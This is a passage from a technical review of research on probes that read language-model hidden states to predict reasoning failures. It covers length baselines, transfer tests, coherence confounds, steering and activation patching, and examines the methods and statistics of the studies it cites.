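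For the larger model, the confidence probe scored a randomly chosen failure partway higher than a randomly chosen near miss 76 per cent of the time. A perfect estimate of the chance of success would always score the near miss higher, because at its last step a near miss still has more than a one in ten chance of reaching the right answer and a failure partway does not. Perhaps a model that can no longer recover has usually settled on its wrong answer, which looks much like having settled on the right one.

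Another probe produced the reverse order from the same hidden states. For wrong traces, this *combined probe* was trained to predict the share of successful rollouts at each step instead of the final answer's correctness. It scored failures partway above near misses only 40 per cent of the time for the larger model and 36 per cent for the smaller. Subhnil and colleagues think the training target produces this order, since near misses by definition end with more successful rollouts. They can't be sure, because the combined probe also processed the whole trace at once, weighted the steps differently and was trained on a different schedule. Whatever the cause, someone who used a probe's score to choose between sampling again and going back a few steps could make opposite choices depending on which probe they used, even on the same model.

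The confidence probe also missed capability gaps and failures partway through a trace at almost the same rate, so Subhnil and colleagues trained a separate classifier to distinguish them. It used *transcoders*, which approximate part of a layer with a very large set of features, only a few active at a time. Given one finished wrong trace per problem, it reached an AUROC of 0.721 for the larger model and 0.667 for the smaller. The best baselines without hidden states scored 0.666 and 0.618. The classifier's lead was 0.055 for the larger model, which meets the required margin of 0.05, and 0.049 for the smaller, which just misses it. The same classifier on ordinary hidden states scored 0.646 and 0.580, below the baselines.

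### A rule that uses only the length

Unrecoverable steps tend to come late, so anyone who always guesses a late step will often be close. Subhnil and colleagues turned this into a baseline called the *length rule*. For a trace with L steps, it guesses

t = round(f × (L − 1))

where f is a single number fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps, the guess is step 15. A guess counts as correct if it falls within two steps of the labelled one, here anywhere from step 13 to step 17. This is a generous tolerance, because each step contains at least 400 tokens.

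A *pointer probe* was trained to predict the unrecoverable step directly, using 8,971 traces in which the smaller model failed partway. It reads the finished trace, including everything after the failure, so it could help diagnose a failure but not prevent one. The probe was also trained to predict the type of failure. Two weightings were tried for this side task, one that gave rare types more weight and one that treated every trace equally.

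Only a *value probe* was tested on the larger model. It estimates the share of successful rollouts at each step, and the definition of the unrecoverable step is then applied to those estimates. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Probe | Model | Probe correct | Length rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, rare types weighted more | Smaller | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Pointer probe, equal weights | Smaller | 45.2% | 46.9% |
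| Value probe, hidden states only | Larger | 42.9% | 50.3% |
| Value probe, with next-token statistics | Larger | 40.5% | 50.3% |

The pointer probe didn't beat the length rule in any of its ten runs on the same 2,289 failures, but it wasn't clearly worse either. With rare types weighted more, the difference was −0.6 points (interval −2.6 to +1.4). A pointer probe tested on a separate set of labels, with none of those problems in its training data, also didn't beat the rule in any of its five runs.

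The probe did more than copy the rule. On about a third of the failures, only one of the two was correct, and each was correct about equally often. When Subhnil and colleagues averaged the five probes trained with extra weight on rare types, the ensemble beat the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0). With equal weights, the lead was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. The hidden states therefore probably contain some information about where the failure occurs beyond what the trace's length provides, but the evidence is thin.

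The value probe did worse than the length rule in every run. Its estimates for the larger model were off by an average of 0.126, compared with 0.109 for predicting zero at every step.

The confidence probe's score also does not fall sharply when recovery becomes impossible. In the larger model, the probe's predicted chance of success was 3.5 percentage points lower at the unrecoverable step than at other steps of the same trace, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps at a similar position in the trace. The smaller model had no detectable difference at matched positions.

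### Why the unrecoverable step is hard to find

Under this definition, the unrecoverable step can depend on what the model writes later, which is a problem for a probe that reads only a prefix. In the field problem from earlier, the unrecoverable step was step 5, after the model had decided at step 4 to check its work. If the model had multiplied 20 by 40 at step 4 and never checked, the best reachable value would have fallen to 0.1 at step 3, and step 3 would have been unrecoverable. A probe that stops at step 3 reads the same hidden states in both cases, so it can't give the right answer for both.

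Subhnil and colleagues prove a general version of this. No function of the prefix can return the best reachable value exactly unless that value is the same for every wrong trace that could follow the prefix. Otherwise, even a perfect probe can predict only an average. They did not measure how much the value varies in practice, and the proof does not cover the pointer probe, which takes the whole trace as input.

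They give two other possible reasons for the negative result. One is the bug that made their code read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. They did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. The other, which they think matters more, is noise in the labels, which are based on 4 to 16 rollouts at each tested prefix. Labels from 16 rollouts had 75 per cent agreement with a more heavily sampled reference, and labels from 8 had 64 per cent. The highest score a predictor could reach against these labels is therefore unknown, and 46 per cent may be closer to it than it seems.

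Rollouts can also locate the step without a probe. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that tests every second step and then narrows down the interval in which recovery disappears. It came within two steps of the label in 80.4 per cent of cases, using an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. But the search used the same rollouts that had produced the labels, so this figure isn't comparable with the probes' scores. The search could also use about 108,000 tokens per trace (four rollouts at each of 6.6 prefixes, with up to 4,096 tokens per rollout), while the original attempts had a limit of about 16,000.

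### Finding the first invalid step

The first invalid step should be an easier target, because its label doesn't depend on what the model might have written next. Alvarez and Baheri looked for it in several benchmarks, including ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with the first wrong step marked. They averaged the hidden states over each step and tracked how this average changed between steps, expecting a jump at the first error.

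Their "teacher" measures each step against the average of the trace's correct steps. It has to be told which steps are correct, so it can't check a new trace. They use it to estimate how strong the signal could be. They then trained a "student", a recurrent neural network, to imitate the teacher without those labels. On ProcessBench, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC for wrong steps | First error located |
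|---|---|---|
| Teacher, given the labels | 0.910 | 68.7% |
| Student | 0.750 | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 24.4% |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.571 | 46.3% |

The uncertainty measure is the worst of the four at separating right steps from wrong ones, yet it located the first error more often than the student or the linear probe. This may be because some traces contain no error. If flagging nothing on those traces counts as a success, a detector that rarely flags errors can do well. Wang and colleagues avoid this by measuring accuracy separately on traces with an error (a) and without one (b), and combining them as 2ab/(a + b). A detector that never flags an error then scores zero. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On PRM800K, another set of mathematical solutions with labelled steps, the student located 92.9 per cent of first errors, the linear probe 68.8 per cent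 and the uncertainty measure 43.8 per cent.

The AUROC column has a different weakness, because a step's position alone could produce a high score. Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong, so within any trace that contains an error, the step number separates right steps from wrong ones perfectly. Its AUROC over many traces would be lower but could still be high, and none of their baselines uses position. Subhnil and colleagues compared hidden states with position for the unrecoverable step. The distance of each hidden state from those in correct traces of the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.55 or 0.56, while the step's relative position alone gave 0.63 to 0.74.

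In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) argue that studying how a model makes errors requires steps the model wrote itself, which existing benchmarks do not provide. They had Llama-3.1-8B evaluate logical expressions, do arithmetic and solve school mathematics problems. A logistic-regression probe on each step's average hidden state was close to chance at finding wrong steps, with AUROCs of 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56 respectively. Zhao and colleagues then mapped which internal features influenced which others during each step and trained a classifier on the shape of the resulting graph. It scored 0.76, 0.92 and 0.70, so the model's computation contained signs of error that the linear probe missed. They consider the method too computationally demanding for practical monitoring. Only 0.2 per cent of steps in the logic task were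 wrong, which makes any probe harder to train.

Lu and colleagues' probe for faulty sentences scored well above these near-chance results, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.93 on three models, including the same version of Llama. The tasks and labels differ, and the labels may explain part of the gap. The AI judge that labelled the sentences had guidance on whether the final answer was right. Between 14 and 39 per cent of sentences counted as faulty, and these probably clustered in failing traces. A probe could then score well by detecting failing traces, without identifying which sentences in them were wrong. Comparing only sentences from the same trace would test for this, much as comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty.

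Judges also disagree about individual steps. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check the factual accuracy of medical reasoning. Two of the judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main judge found errors in 22 per cent of the steps that Qwen3-8B wrote for a set of questions it answered correctly. A probe can therefore predict the final answer well while missing many faulty steps.

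### Right answers that the model abandons

Some traces reach the right answer before ending on a wrong one. *ThinkBrake* (2025) forced a small Qwen model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Stopping each trace at the best moment, chosen with knowledge of the correct answer, reduced the error rate on mathematics to 6 per cent, an improvement of 8 per cent over letting the model finish. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that roughly 100 steps after a model first reached the right answer, the chance that its current answer was still right had fallen to about 0.2. Selection may explain part of this fall, since a model that reasons for that long is probably working on a hard problem.

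The LessWrong post *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer* tested whether a probe can predict when a model will switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Gemma 4 12B answered 1,198 multiple-choice questions, and in 14.9 per cent of cases it had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. In reruns of those questions, it did so again 46.8 per cent of the time.

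Guessing could produce the same pattern. A model that guessed afresh among four options at nine checkpoints would pick the right one at least once 92 per cent of the time. But in about a quarter of the reruns, the model lost an answer it had given a probability above 0.9, which guessing explains less well. A commenter suggested sampling several continuations from the point where the answer was right. The author replied that a lucky guess on a hard question would also tend to disappear in those continuations, so the test would not distinguish the two explanations.

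The author trained linear probes on hidden states from nine checkpoints in each of 1,500 attempts. The probe that predicted any change of answer was the most accurate, but halting the model when it predicted a change helped least, because some changes are corrections. A probe that predicted only changes from right to wrong helped most, raising accuracy by at most 5.2 per cent on questions where the model had lost a right answer. That figure excludes the harm from halting attempts at other questions where the model would have corrected a mistake. Only 1,085 of the 13,500 training examples preceded a change from right to wrong, and the author suggests that more and cleaner examples might improve the probe.

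He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, predicted changes in a model's answer between turns of a conversation rather than within a trace. After Gemma 3 4B answered a mathematics question, they repeatedly told it either "Think again" or "You are wrong". A linear probe's predicted probability of a change rose from 0.50 at the start of the network to 0.89 by layer 3 with "Think again", but never exceeded 0.58 with "You are wrong". They say they evaluated the probe by its accuracy but label these figures as predicted probabilities, and they give no error bars. The probe also treats a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong.

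*ROM* (2026) controls more carefully for position and wording. Its logistic-regression probe detects the point at which Qwen3-8B has finished its first correct solution and starts to reason unnecessarily. It was trained on the 20 tokens on either side of this point in 61 responses to mathematics problems. A classifier given only each token's position performed at chance, and the probe performed about as well when the tokens were matched by position. The hidden states also distinguished the ends of correct solutions from those of incorrect ones, although both used similar closing phrases. A linear probe can therefore locate at least one kind of boundary in a trace, but this boundary follows a correct solution, and the model may still go on to give the right answer.

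## Testing the probe on errors and tasks it was not trained on

A probe can score well by detecting a *spurious correlate*, a feature that is correlated with failure in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a model fails mostly on problems with fractions. A probe that detects only fractions will predict failure well, even on new problems from the same benchmark. On a benchmark without fractions, the probe would do no better than chance. If the fraction problems were easy for the model and the others hard, it would do worse than chance.

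Held-out data of the same kind as the training data can't expose a spurious correlate, so researchers have to change the conditions. They can hold out whole problems, whole types of error or whole datasets, in increasing order of severity. The hardest test uses cases built so that the suspected correlate and the label disagree. Failing any of these tests counts against a probe, but passing one rules out only the correlates that the change affected.

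### Planted errors of five types

Goel and colleagues used the first two tests on their chained arithmetic problems with planted false values that later steps carried forward. They had 1,400 traces of 500 problems, each with two to four linked steps. Linear probes learned to distinguish corrupted contexts from clean ones in four small models. One model was run both with and without extended reasoning, making five settings.

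Reading the last token of the prompt, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.994. At the embedding layer, which knows only the token itself, the score was exactly 0.5. Holding out whole problems changed the best scores by at most 0.003. Goel and colleagues then trained on four types of error and tested on the fifth:

| Error type kept out of training | How the false value arises | AUROC across the five settings |
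|---|---|---|
| Off by one | Adds 1 to the right value | 0.916 to 0.992 |
| Wrong operator | For example, adds instead of multiplying | 0.930 to 1.00 |
| Wrong percentage base | Uses 100 − p instead of p | 0.987 to 1.00 |
| Wrong unit | For example, confuses hours and minutes | 1.00 |
| Wrong magnitude | Multiplies by 10 | 1.00 |

The probes therefore did more than memorise what each type of error looks like. But the test may have been easier than it seems, because Goel and colleagues pooled the clean traces across these splits. If they trained and tested on the same clean traces, a probe with thousands of weights could have learned to give those specific traces low scores, which would raise the AUROC on any new error.

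The five types may also share surface cues. When Goel and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, a probe on the embedding layer reached about 0.91. At that layer, the average reflects only which tokens the prompt contains and how often, so much of the label can be predicted from the words and digits alone. Perhaps the templates tend to produce round numbers and the planted errors don't. They acknowledge in a footnote that digits, units, magnitude and length correlate with the label. Their baselines without hidden states reached at most 0.694, but these used only the model's token probabilities and so understate how well the text predicts the label.

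Even a perfect score here would not show that the probe detects errors before they appear in the text, because the false value is already there and a reader could find it by recalculating the earlier steps.

The probes also don't predict whether an error will make the model fail. Goel and colleagues counted a failure when the model solved the clean version of a problem but not the corrupted one. The probes predicted these failures with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. With extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9 to 1.2 per cent, while the probe's detection score barely changed. Accuracy on clean problems also fell, from 29.1 to 12.8 per cent, so the planted errors explain only part of the drop on corrupted problems.

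This negative result has two limits. Goel and colleagues predicted failure using scores from probes trained to detect corruption, and a probe trained on the failures themselves might do better. The sample was also small. The reported percentages fit 86 problems per condition. The models solved at most 27 of these in the clean version, so no setting can have had more than 27 failures. With so few failures, a useless probe's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of at least about 0.07, so a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed.

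### From sums to word problems

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to detect an error just before the model writes it. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and read the hidden state at the equals sign, where a reader can work out the right answer but can't see what the model will write. The model got only about 1 per cent of such sums wrong, nearly always in the hundreds digit. The researchers therefore collected 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, and labelled each by its hundreds digit alone.

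One of the five detectors combined two linear classifiers, one to predict the digit the model was about to write and one to predict the correct digit. It flagged an error when the two disagreed. In the deeper layers, most of the detectors were right more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simpler probe that had to produce the digit as a single number, w·h + b, failed. The model seems to arrange the digits in a circle, so no single direction puts them in order.

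A detector might succeed by doing the addition itself. To check, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained probes to read the two input numbers from an early layer, which recovered each digit 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Probes could read the correct sum only from much deeper layers. If they were adding the numbers themselves, they should have been able to produce the sum from the early layer too.

They then applied the detectors, without retraining, to 685 steps from word problems that need only addition. The accuracy was about 85 per cent, close to that of detectors trained on such steps. This is real transfer, but across a small distance:

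- The model wrote every calculation in the same fixed format, a+b=c, in both settings, so the detectors always read the same symbol in nearly the same surroundings.
- Both settings used only addition, with three-digit numbers in the questions.
- The detectors look for a wrong digit. They would miss the mistake in the egg problem, where the model chose the wrong calculation and carried it out correctly.

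When the model explained its reasoning freely, accuracy fell to 72 per cent for the best detector, a small neural network, and to 68 per cent for the pair of linear classifiers. These detectors had been trained on a wider range of sums, with numbers of up to five digits.

The wrong equations in the word-problem data also tend to come later in their traces than the correct ones, because Sun, Stolfo and Sachan took the first wrong equation from each trace with an error and the first equation from each trace without one. A detector trained on these steps could therefore learn position instead of error. A detector trained on isolated sums can't have learned this, which makes its 85 per cent more convincing than the same score from a detector trained on the word problems. That detector might still flag later steps just for being unfamiliar, because they often add larger running totals than any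 in its training data.

The test set also had equal numbers of right and wrong steps, whereas the model normally got 94 per cent of its properly formatted steps right. At that rate, only about one in four alarms would be correct for a detector that was 85 per cent accurate on both right and wrong steps.

### Moving to another dataset

A probe's score on its own dataset does not reliably predict its score on another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports results for probes that were trained on one of three question sets to predict whether an answer is right, then tested on the others. On Llama, the probes beat always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and by 15.2 on the others. On Gemma and Qwen, the transferred probes did worse on average than always guessing the more common label.

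Some probes do worse than chance on data unlike their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes for different kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B all scored above 0.95 on their own kind, but one trained on an unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that the probe relied on a feature that went with lying in its training data and with truth elsewhere, much like the fractions in the invented example. Training on all the kinds together gave high scores on every one, so the hidden states contained a direction that worked for all of them, but the original training data was too narrow to single it out.

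*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on compressed hidden states. With the states compressed to two numbers, a probe still beat chance on questions like those in its training data. On a different set of questions, it lost all its predictive power once the compression left 16 numbers or fewer.

Other probes transfer well. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a small neural network used as a probe and trained on school mathematics worked almost as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on olympiad problems. Transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse. The paper suggests that the probe captures general properties of the hidden state instead of surface cues specific to one dataset. But a cue that predicts failure in both datasets, such as difficulty, would transfer too.

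Probes that predict trace length can also transfer to new datasets. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model still had to write. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat a constant guess in 29 of 44 cases on other datasets, even though the constant was the best one for the new dataset. A probe that predicted failure only through expected length could therefore pass a transfer test.

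Comparing a probe with a text baseline is more informative when both are tested on a kind of data they were not trained on. Reblitz-Richardson used sentences whose moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The sentences followed four patterns that shared almost no key words. A probe and a word-count classifier were each trained on three patterns and tested on the fourth. The probe was right 84.8 per cent of the time and the classifier 59.8 per cent. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports a similar gap in predicting how long a model will reason. A word-frequency model nearly matched the probe on one set of problems, but scored 0.603 against the probe's 0.78 on held-out olympiad problems. In both cases the probe had learned something that the simple text classifier had not, although a stronger text classifier might have done as well.

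Researchers can also keep the dataset and change only the wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests truth probes on statements reworded without changing their meaning, and uses the model's token probabilities to measure how unusual each rewording is. It concludes that these probes depend on a superficial resemblance to the model's training text.

### When coherence and correctness disagree

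Kim, In and colleagues (2026) suspected in *PAIR* that probes for correct steps mainly detect *coherence*, meaning how well a step fits the text before it. In a trace without errors, a coherent step is probably correct because it follows naturally from correct work. After an error, a step can be coherent but wrong because it builds on the error. A step that repairs the error is less coherent, since it contradicts the earlier text.

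Kim and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B as an agent that uses software tools over several turns. They trained linear probes to distinguish right turns from wrong ones when all the earlier turns were correct. They then tested the probes after GPT-4o-mini had rewritten one earlier turn to include a plausible mistake, such as misreading a tool's output. The turn the probes judged stayed the same, but the AUROC of the probes on hidden states fell markedly. On one benchmark, their accuracy was 85 to 90 per cent when the mistake was in the turn just before, but 60 to 68 per cent when it was seven or more turns back.

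A further test used wrong turns that read smoothly and right turns that contradicted an earlier mistake, so that coherence was a misleading sign of correctness. All three versions of the hidden-state probe scored at or below chance, but a probe that used only attention statistics, which summarise how much the model draws on different parts of the text, stayed well above chance.

The paper describes this second test inconsistently. In the main text, right and wrong turns both follow a prefix containing a mistake, but in the appendix only the right turns do, and the wrong turns follow clean prefixes. If the appendix is accurate, a probe could perform below chance just by giving lower scores to turns that follow a mistake, whether or not it tracked coherence. This is plausible, since Goel and colleagues found that planted errors are easy to read from hidden states. The first experiment doesn't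 have this problem, but it shows only that the probes depend on the earlier text.

If the coherence explanation is right, a probe used to monitor long reasoning could miss a mistake when the later steps are consistent with it. In the field problem, the model counted two sides of the field instead of four, then calculated an area of 800 square metres. A probe that tracks coherence would not flag that calculation, and might raise an alarm if the model stopped to correct itself. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second classifier, which used attention statistics and was trained on prefixes both with and without mistakes. Leaving any one of their four types of mistake out of its training data lowered its AUROC on that type by at most 0.025.

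A probe trained to detect whether an argument is valid can instead detect whether the model will judge it valid. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B grade mathematical solutions that all reached the right answer. Some were valid, and others had a flaw such as a missing step or steps in the wrong order. They trained a logistic-regression probe to detect validity from the last token of the solution, using only solutions that the model went on to grade correctly. The model therefore accepted every valid solution in these data and rejected every flawed one, so a probe that detects the coming verdict would be exactly as accurate on them as one that detects validity.

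The probe was right 89 per cent of the time on new solutions of the same kind, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model accepted. A check with random labels had revealed no problem, because such checks can't rule out that a probe is detecting something that only correlates with its target.

Another possible explanation is that the flaws the model missed are harder to detect. Even a probe whose training data included such cases did little better than chance on them, so the hidden states may contain no linear sign of these flaws. Under either explanation, the 89 per cent applies only where the model was going to reach the right verdict anyway, which is where a monitor is least needed.

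### A test plan for trace length

Trace length is an obvious correlate to check. On school mathematics, Kirin got an AUROC of 0.687 from three measures of length alone and 0.745 from hidden states, though a tight token limit had distorted many of the labels. In tests by Subhnil and colleagues, no single probe located the failing step better than a rule based only on length.

Hidden states also carry information about how much text is still to come, so reading every trace at the same token doesn't solve the problem. Merzouk and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict the length of Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to school mathematics problems, with an average error of 42 tokens. Always guessing the median length gave an average error of 59.

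Suppose a probe reads the hidden state after 200 tokens of reasoning and predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.80, and failed attempts are usually longer. A test of whether the probe relies on length could go as follows:

1. Check that length could explain the score. Measure how well the final length alone predicts failure, and train a second linear probe to predict that length from the same hidden states. If either result is at chance, length is not the explanation.
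2. Raise the token limit until almost every attempt finishes, and drop the rest. Otherwise, some attempts count as wrong only because they are long.
3. Without retraining the failure probe, sample several attempts at each of many new problems. For each problem, pick one right and one wrong attempt that both run past 200 tokens.
4. Sort these pairs by which attempt is longer, and count how often the probe gives the wrong attempt the higher risk.

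The table gives the share of pairs that each of three idealised probes would order correctly. The 70 per cent in the last column is only an example.

| Pair | Detects only length | Detects only difficulty | Detects failure regardless of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempt is longer | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Lengths within 5 per cent | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Wrong attempt is shorter | 0% | 50% | 70% |

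The pairs of nearly equal length are the main test. If the probe orders only about half of them correctly, the result counts against it, however high its original AUROC. If it orders well under half of the pairs in the last row correctly, that is further evidence that it follows length, because it would be rating the longer attempt as more likely to be wrong even when that attempt was right. Results from that row need some caution, because unusually short wrong attempts may be hasty answers, a different kind of failure from the one the probe learned to detect.

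The test needs enough pairs to detect a modest effect. If a probe orders 60 per cent of them correctly, and each pair comes from a different problem, the 95 per cent interval excludes 50 per cent only when

n ≥ 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² = 92.2

so at least 93 pairs of nearly equal length are necessary. About 200 would give a four in five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

If the probe fails, researchers can train a new one on pairs of equal length and test it on other such pairs. If the new probe succeeds, the hidden states contain a sign of reasoning failure, and the first probe had learned an easier cue. If it also fails, there is little reason to think that a linear probe can find anything beyond length at that point in the trace.

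As a second check, researchers could change the length directly by asking the model to explain its steps more fully, then run the unchanged probe on the new traces. Suppose this doubles the traces' length but leaves the success rate at 80 per cent. If the share of attempts that trigger an alarm rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the probe is responding to length, or to something else about the longer style, rather than to a higher risk of failure.

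## Testing whether the signal is used and whether it can be acted on

Passing every test so far does not show whether the model's own computation depends on what the probe detects, or whether acting on the probe's alarms improves results. The first can be true without the second, because even a signal that the model uses is of little help if nothing can repair the attempt.

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe to raise accuracy, and when all four failed, they concluded that the signal is not causal. Only two of the four, steering and patching, test whether the model uses the signal, because they change the hidden states. The other two, choosing among attempts and retrying, test whether the probe's warnings are useful.

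### Steering along the probe's direction

*Steering* means changing hidden states along a chosen direction while the model writes. If the model relies on the information along that direction, its output should change. Yuan and colleagues took the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as the error direction ŵ. They replaced each hidden state h with

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Here h·ŵ is how far h lies along the error direction, and the formula multiplies that distance by 1 − α. Suppose h is (3, 4) and ŵ is (1, 0). With α = 1, h becomes (0, 4), so nothing is left along the error direction. With α = 2 it becomes (−3, 4), and with α = 8 it becomes (−21, 4).

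| α | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 47% | 64% |

The largest gain was 4 points and the largest loss was 6, both at the strongest setting but in different models. If Yuan and colleagues used their usual 200 test problems, these changes amount to only 8 and 12 problems.

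The clearest test is setting α = 1, which removes the error direction completely. Accuracy rose by 2 points in one model and 1 point in the other, so neither model's normal accuracy seems to depend on that direction. But the same information may also lie along other directions, which this test doesn't remove.

Settings of α above 1 reverse the order of the hidden states along ŵ, so the states the probe scored as healthiest now score as the most error-prone. Setting α = 8 also makes the differences along ŵ seven times as large. These settings therefore do not test a stronger push towards correct reasoning. To push every state the same way, researchers would subtract a fixed amount of ŵ from each.

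The simplified code in the paper also seems to apply weights learned from standardised hidden states to unstandardised ones. Unless the full code corrects for this, the experiment changed a somewhat different direction from the one the probe uses.

### Random directions as a control

Any large enough change to the hidden states can alter a model's answers, so researchers compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same length. Sahoo and colleagues did this when they steered Qwen3-14B from one type of reasoning towards another, on at most 15 questions that it had got wrong. Their direction corrected 40 per cent of the answers, while random directions corrected 31.7 per cent on average. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one (p = 0.286). With so few questions, the test could have detected only a very large difference. Yuan and colleagues report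 no comparison with random directions, so even the small changes in accuracy they found may not be specific to the error direction.

Random directions can also be too weak a baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, and a model may be insensitive to most directions. When Cox and colleagues steered models towards "yes" or "no", the probe's direction outperformed perpendicular directions most clearly in the larger models. They attribute this to the perpendicular directions having less effect in those models, not to better probes.

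Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare directions more fairly. They measure the side effects of steering along each direction by how much it alters the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences, then compare directions at strengths that alter those predictions equally.

### A good probe can be a poor direction for steering

Sadeghi and Becker also found that the direction that best detects a concept is usually not the one that best changes it. An invented example shows why. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is a sign of failure plus some noise, and the second entry is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). But failing and successful attempts differ on average only in the first entry, so the difference between their averages points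 along (1, 0). Steering along (1, 0) changes only the first entry, while steering along (1, −1) also changes the second, which has nothing to do with failure.

They tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best along directions closer to the difference between averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. They did not study reasoning failures, and they calculated their directions from a formula instead of training logistic probes. Still, Yuan and colleagues steered only along probe weights, so they may have chosen a poor direction for steering a signal that the model does use.

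Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, tried better directions and still failed. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. The model writes out its search and backtracks from dead ends. A program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact, unlike estimates from rollouts.

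Early in the search, probes already predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with probe weights, differences between averages, and directions optimised to make the right answer more likely, but none of these consistently improved its reasoning. This supports Yuan and colleagues' conclusion better than their own steering results do, although a tiny model trained on one puzzle may not behave like a large language model.

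### Copying hidden states between runs

*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt again but replace the hidden state at one layer and token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied state was enough to change the answer.

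Yuan and colleagues took problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and blended hidden states from a right attempt into a new one:

h′ = (1 − α)h_wrong + αh_right

They also subtracted the error direction on the same problems.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Blend, α = 0.3 | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
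| Full replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

The fall to zero doesn't show that the signal is only a readout, though they regard it as their strongest evidence for that. If the output didn't depend on these hidden states, replacing them would have changed nothing. The collapse shows that the output depends heavily on the states as a whole, which also contain the grammar of the sentence, the numbers in use and the current place in the solution. It doesn't show what role, if any, the error signal plays.

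An equal blend also did far more damage than full replacement. Full replacement should have done the most damage if the problem were only that the states from the right attempt didn't fit the new text. A likelier explanation is that an equal blend is a state the model never produces. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan's work on addition illustrates how this could happen. If a model arranges digits in a circle, the point halfway between two opposite digits is the centre, which doesn't represent any digit.

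*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of problem is common. Several standard methods, including patching along a single average direction, produced states outside the model's normal range. Such changes can be harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they can also activate computations the model doesn't normally use.

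The samples were probably tiny as well, since the percentages in the table are consistent with as few as 23 problems for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. Subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent. If the sample was 15 problems, that is only two more correct answers, too few to be evidence that the model uses the signal.

A more precise experiment would copy only the part of the state that lies along the error direction:

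h′ = h_wrong + ((h_right − h_wrong)·ŵ)ŵ

This leaves the rest of the state alone, so a change in the output would be easier to attribute to the signal.

Mehrafarin and Konstas copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run in which the same model answered directly. A minority of the copied states recovered the right answer, and the researchers trained probes that predict which ones will. Because the probes' labels come from the results of this copying, a high score from such a probe indicates that a state can help produce the right answer, not merely that it tends to accompany one.

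Successful patching is good evidence that a signal can affect the output, but weaker evidence that it normally does. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. They then used a method that searches for the direction whose replacement changes the answer. For the types of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes on a pronoun task relied mainly on the added pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found almost no successes that depended on unusual activity of this kind.

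### A direction that triggers self-correction

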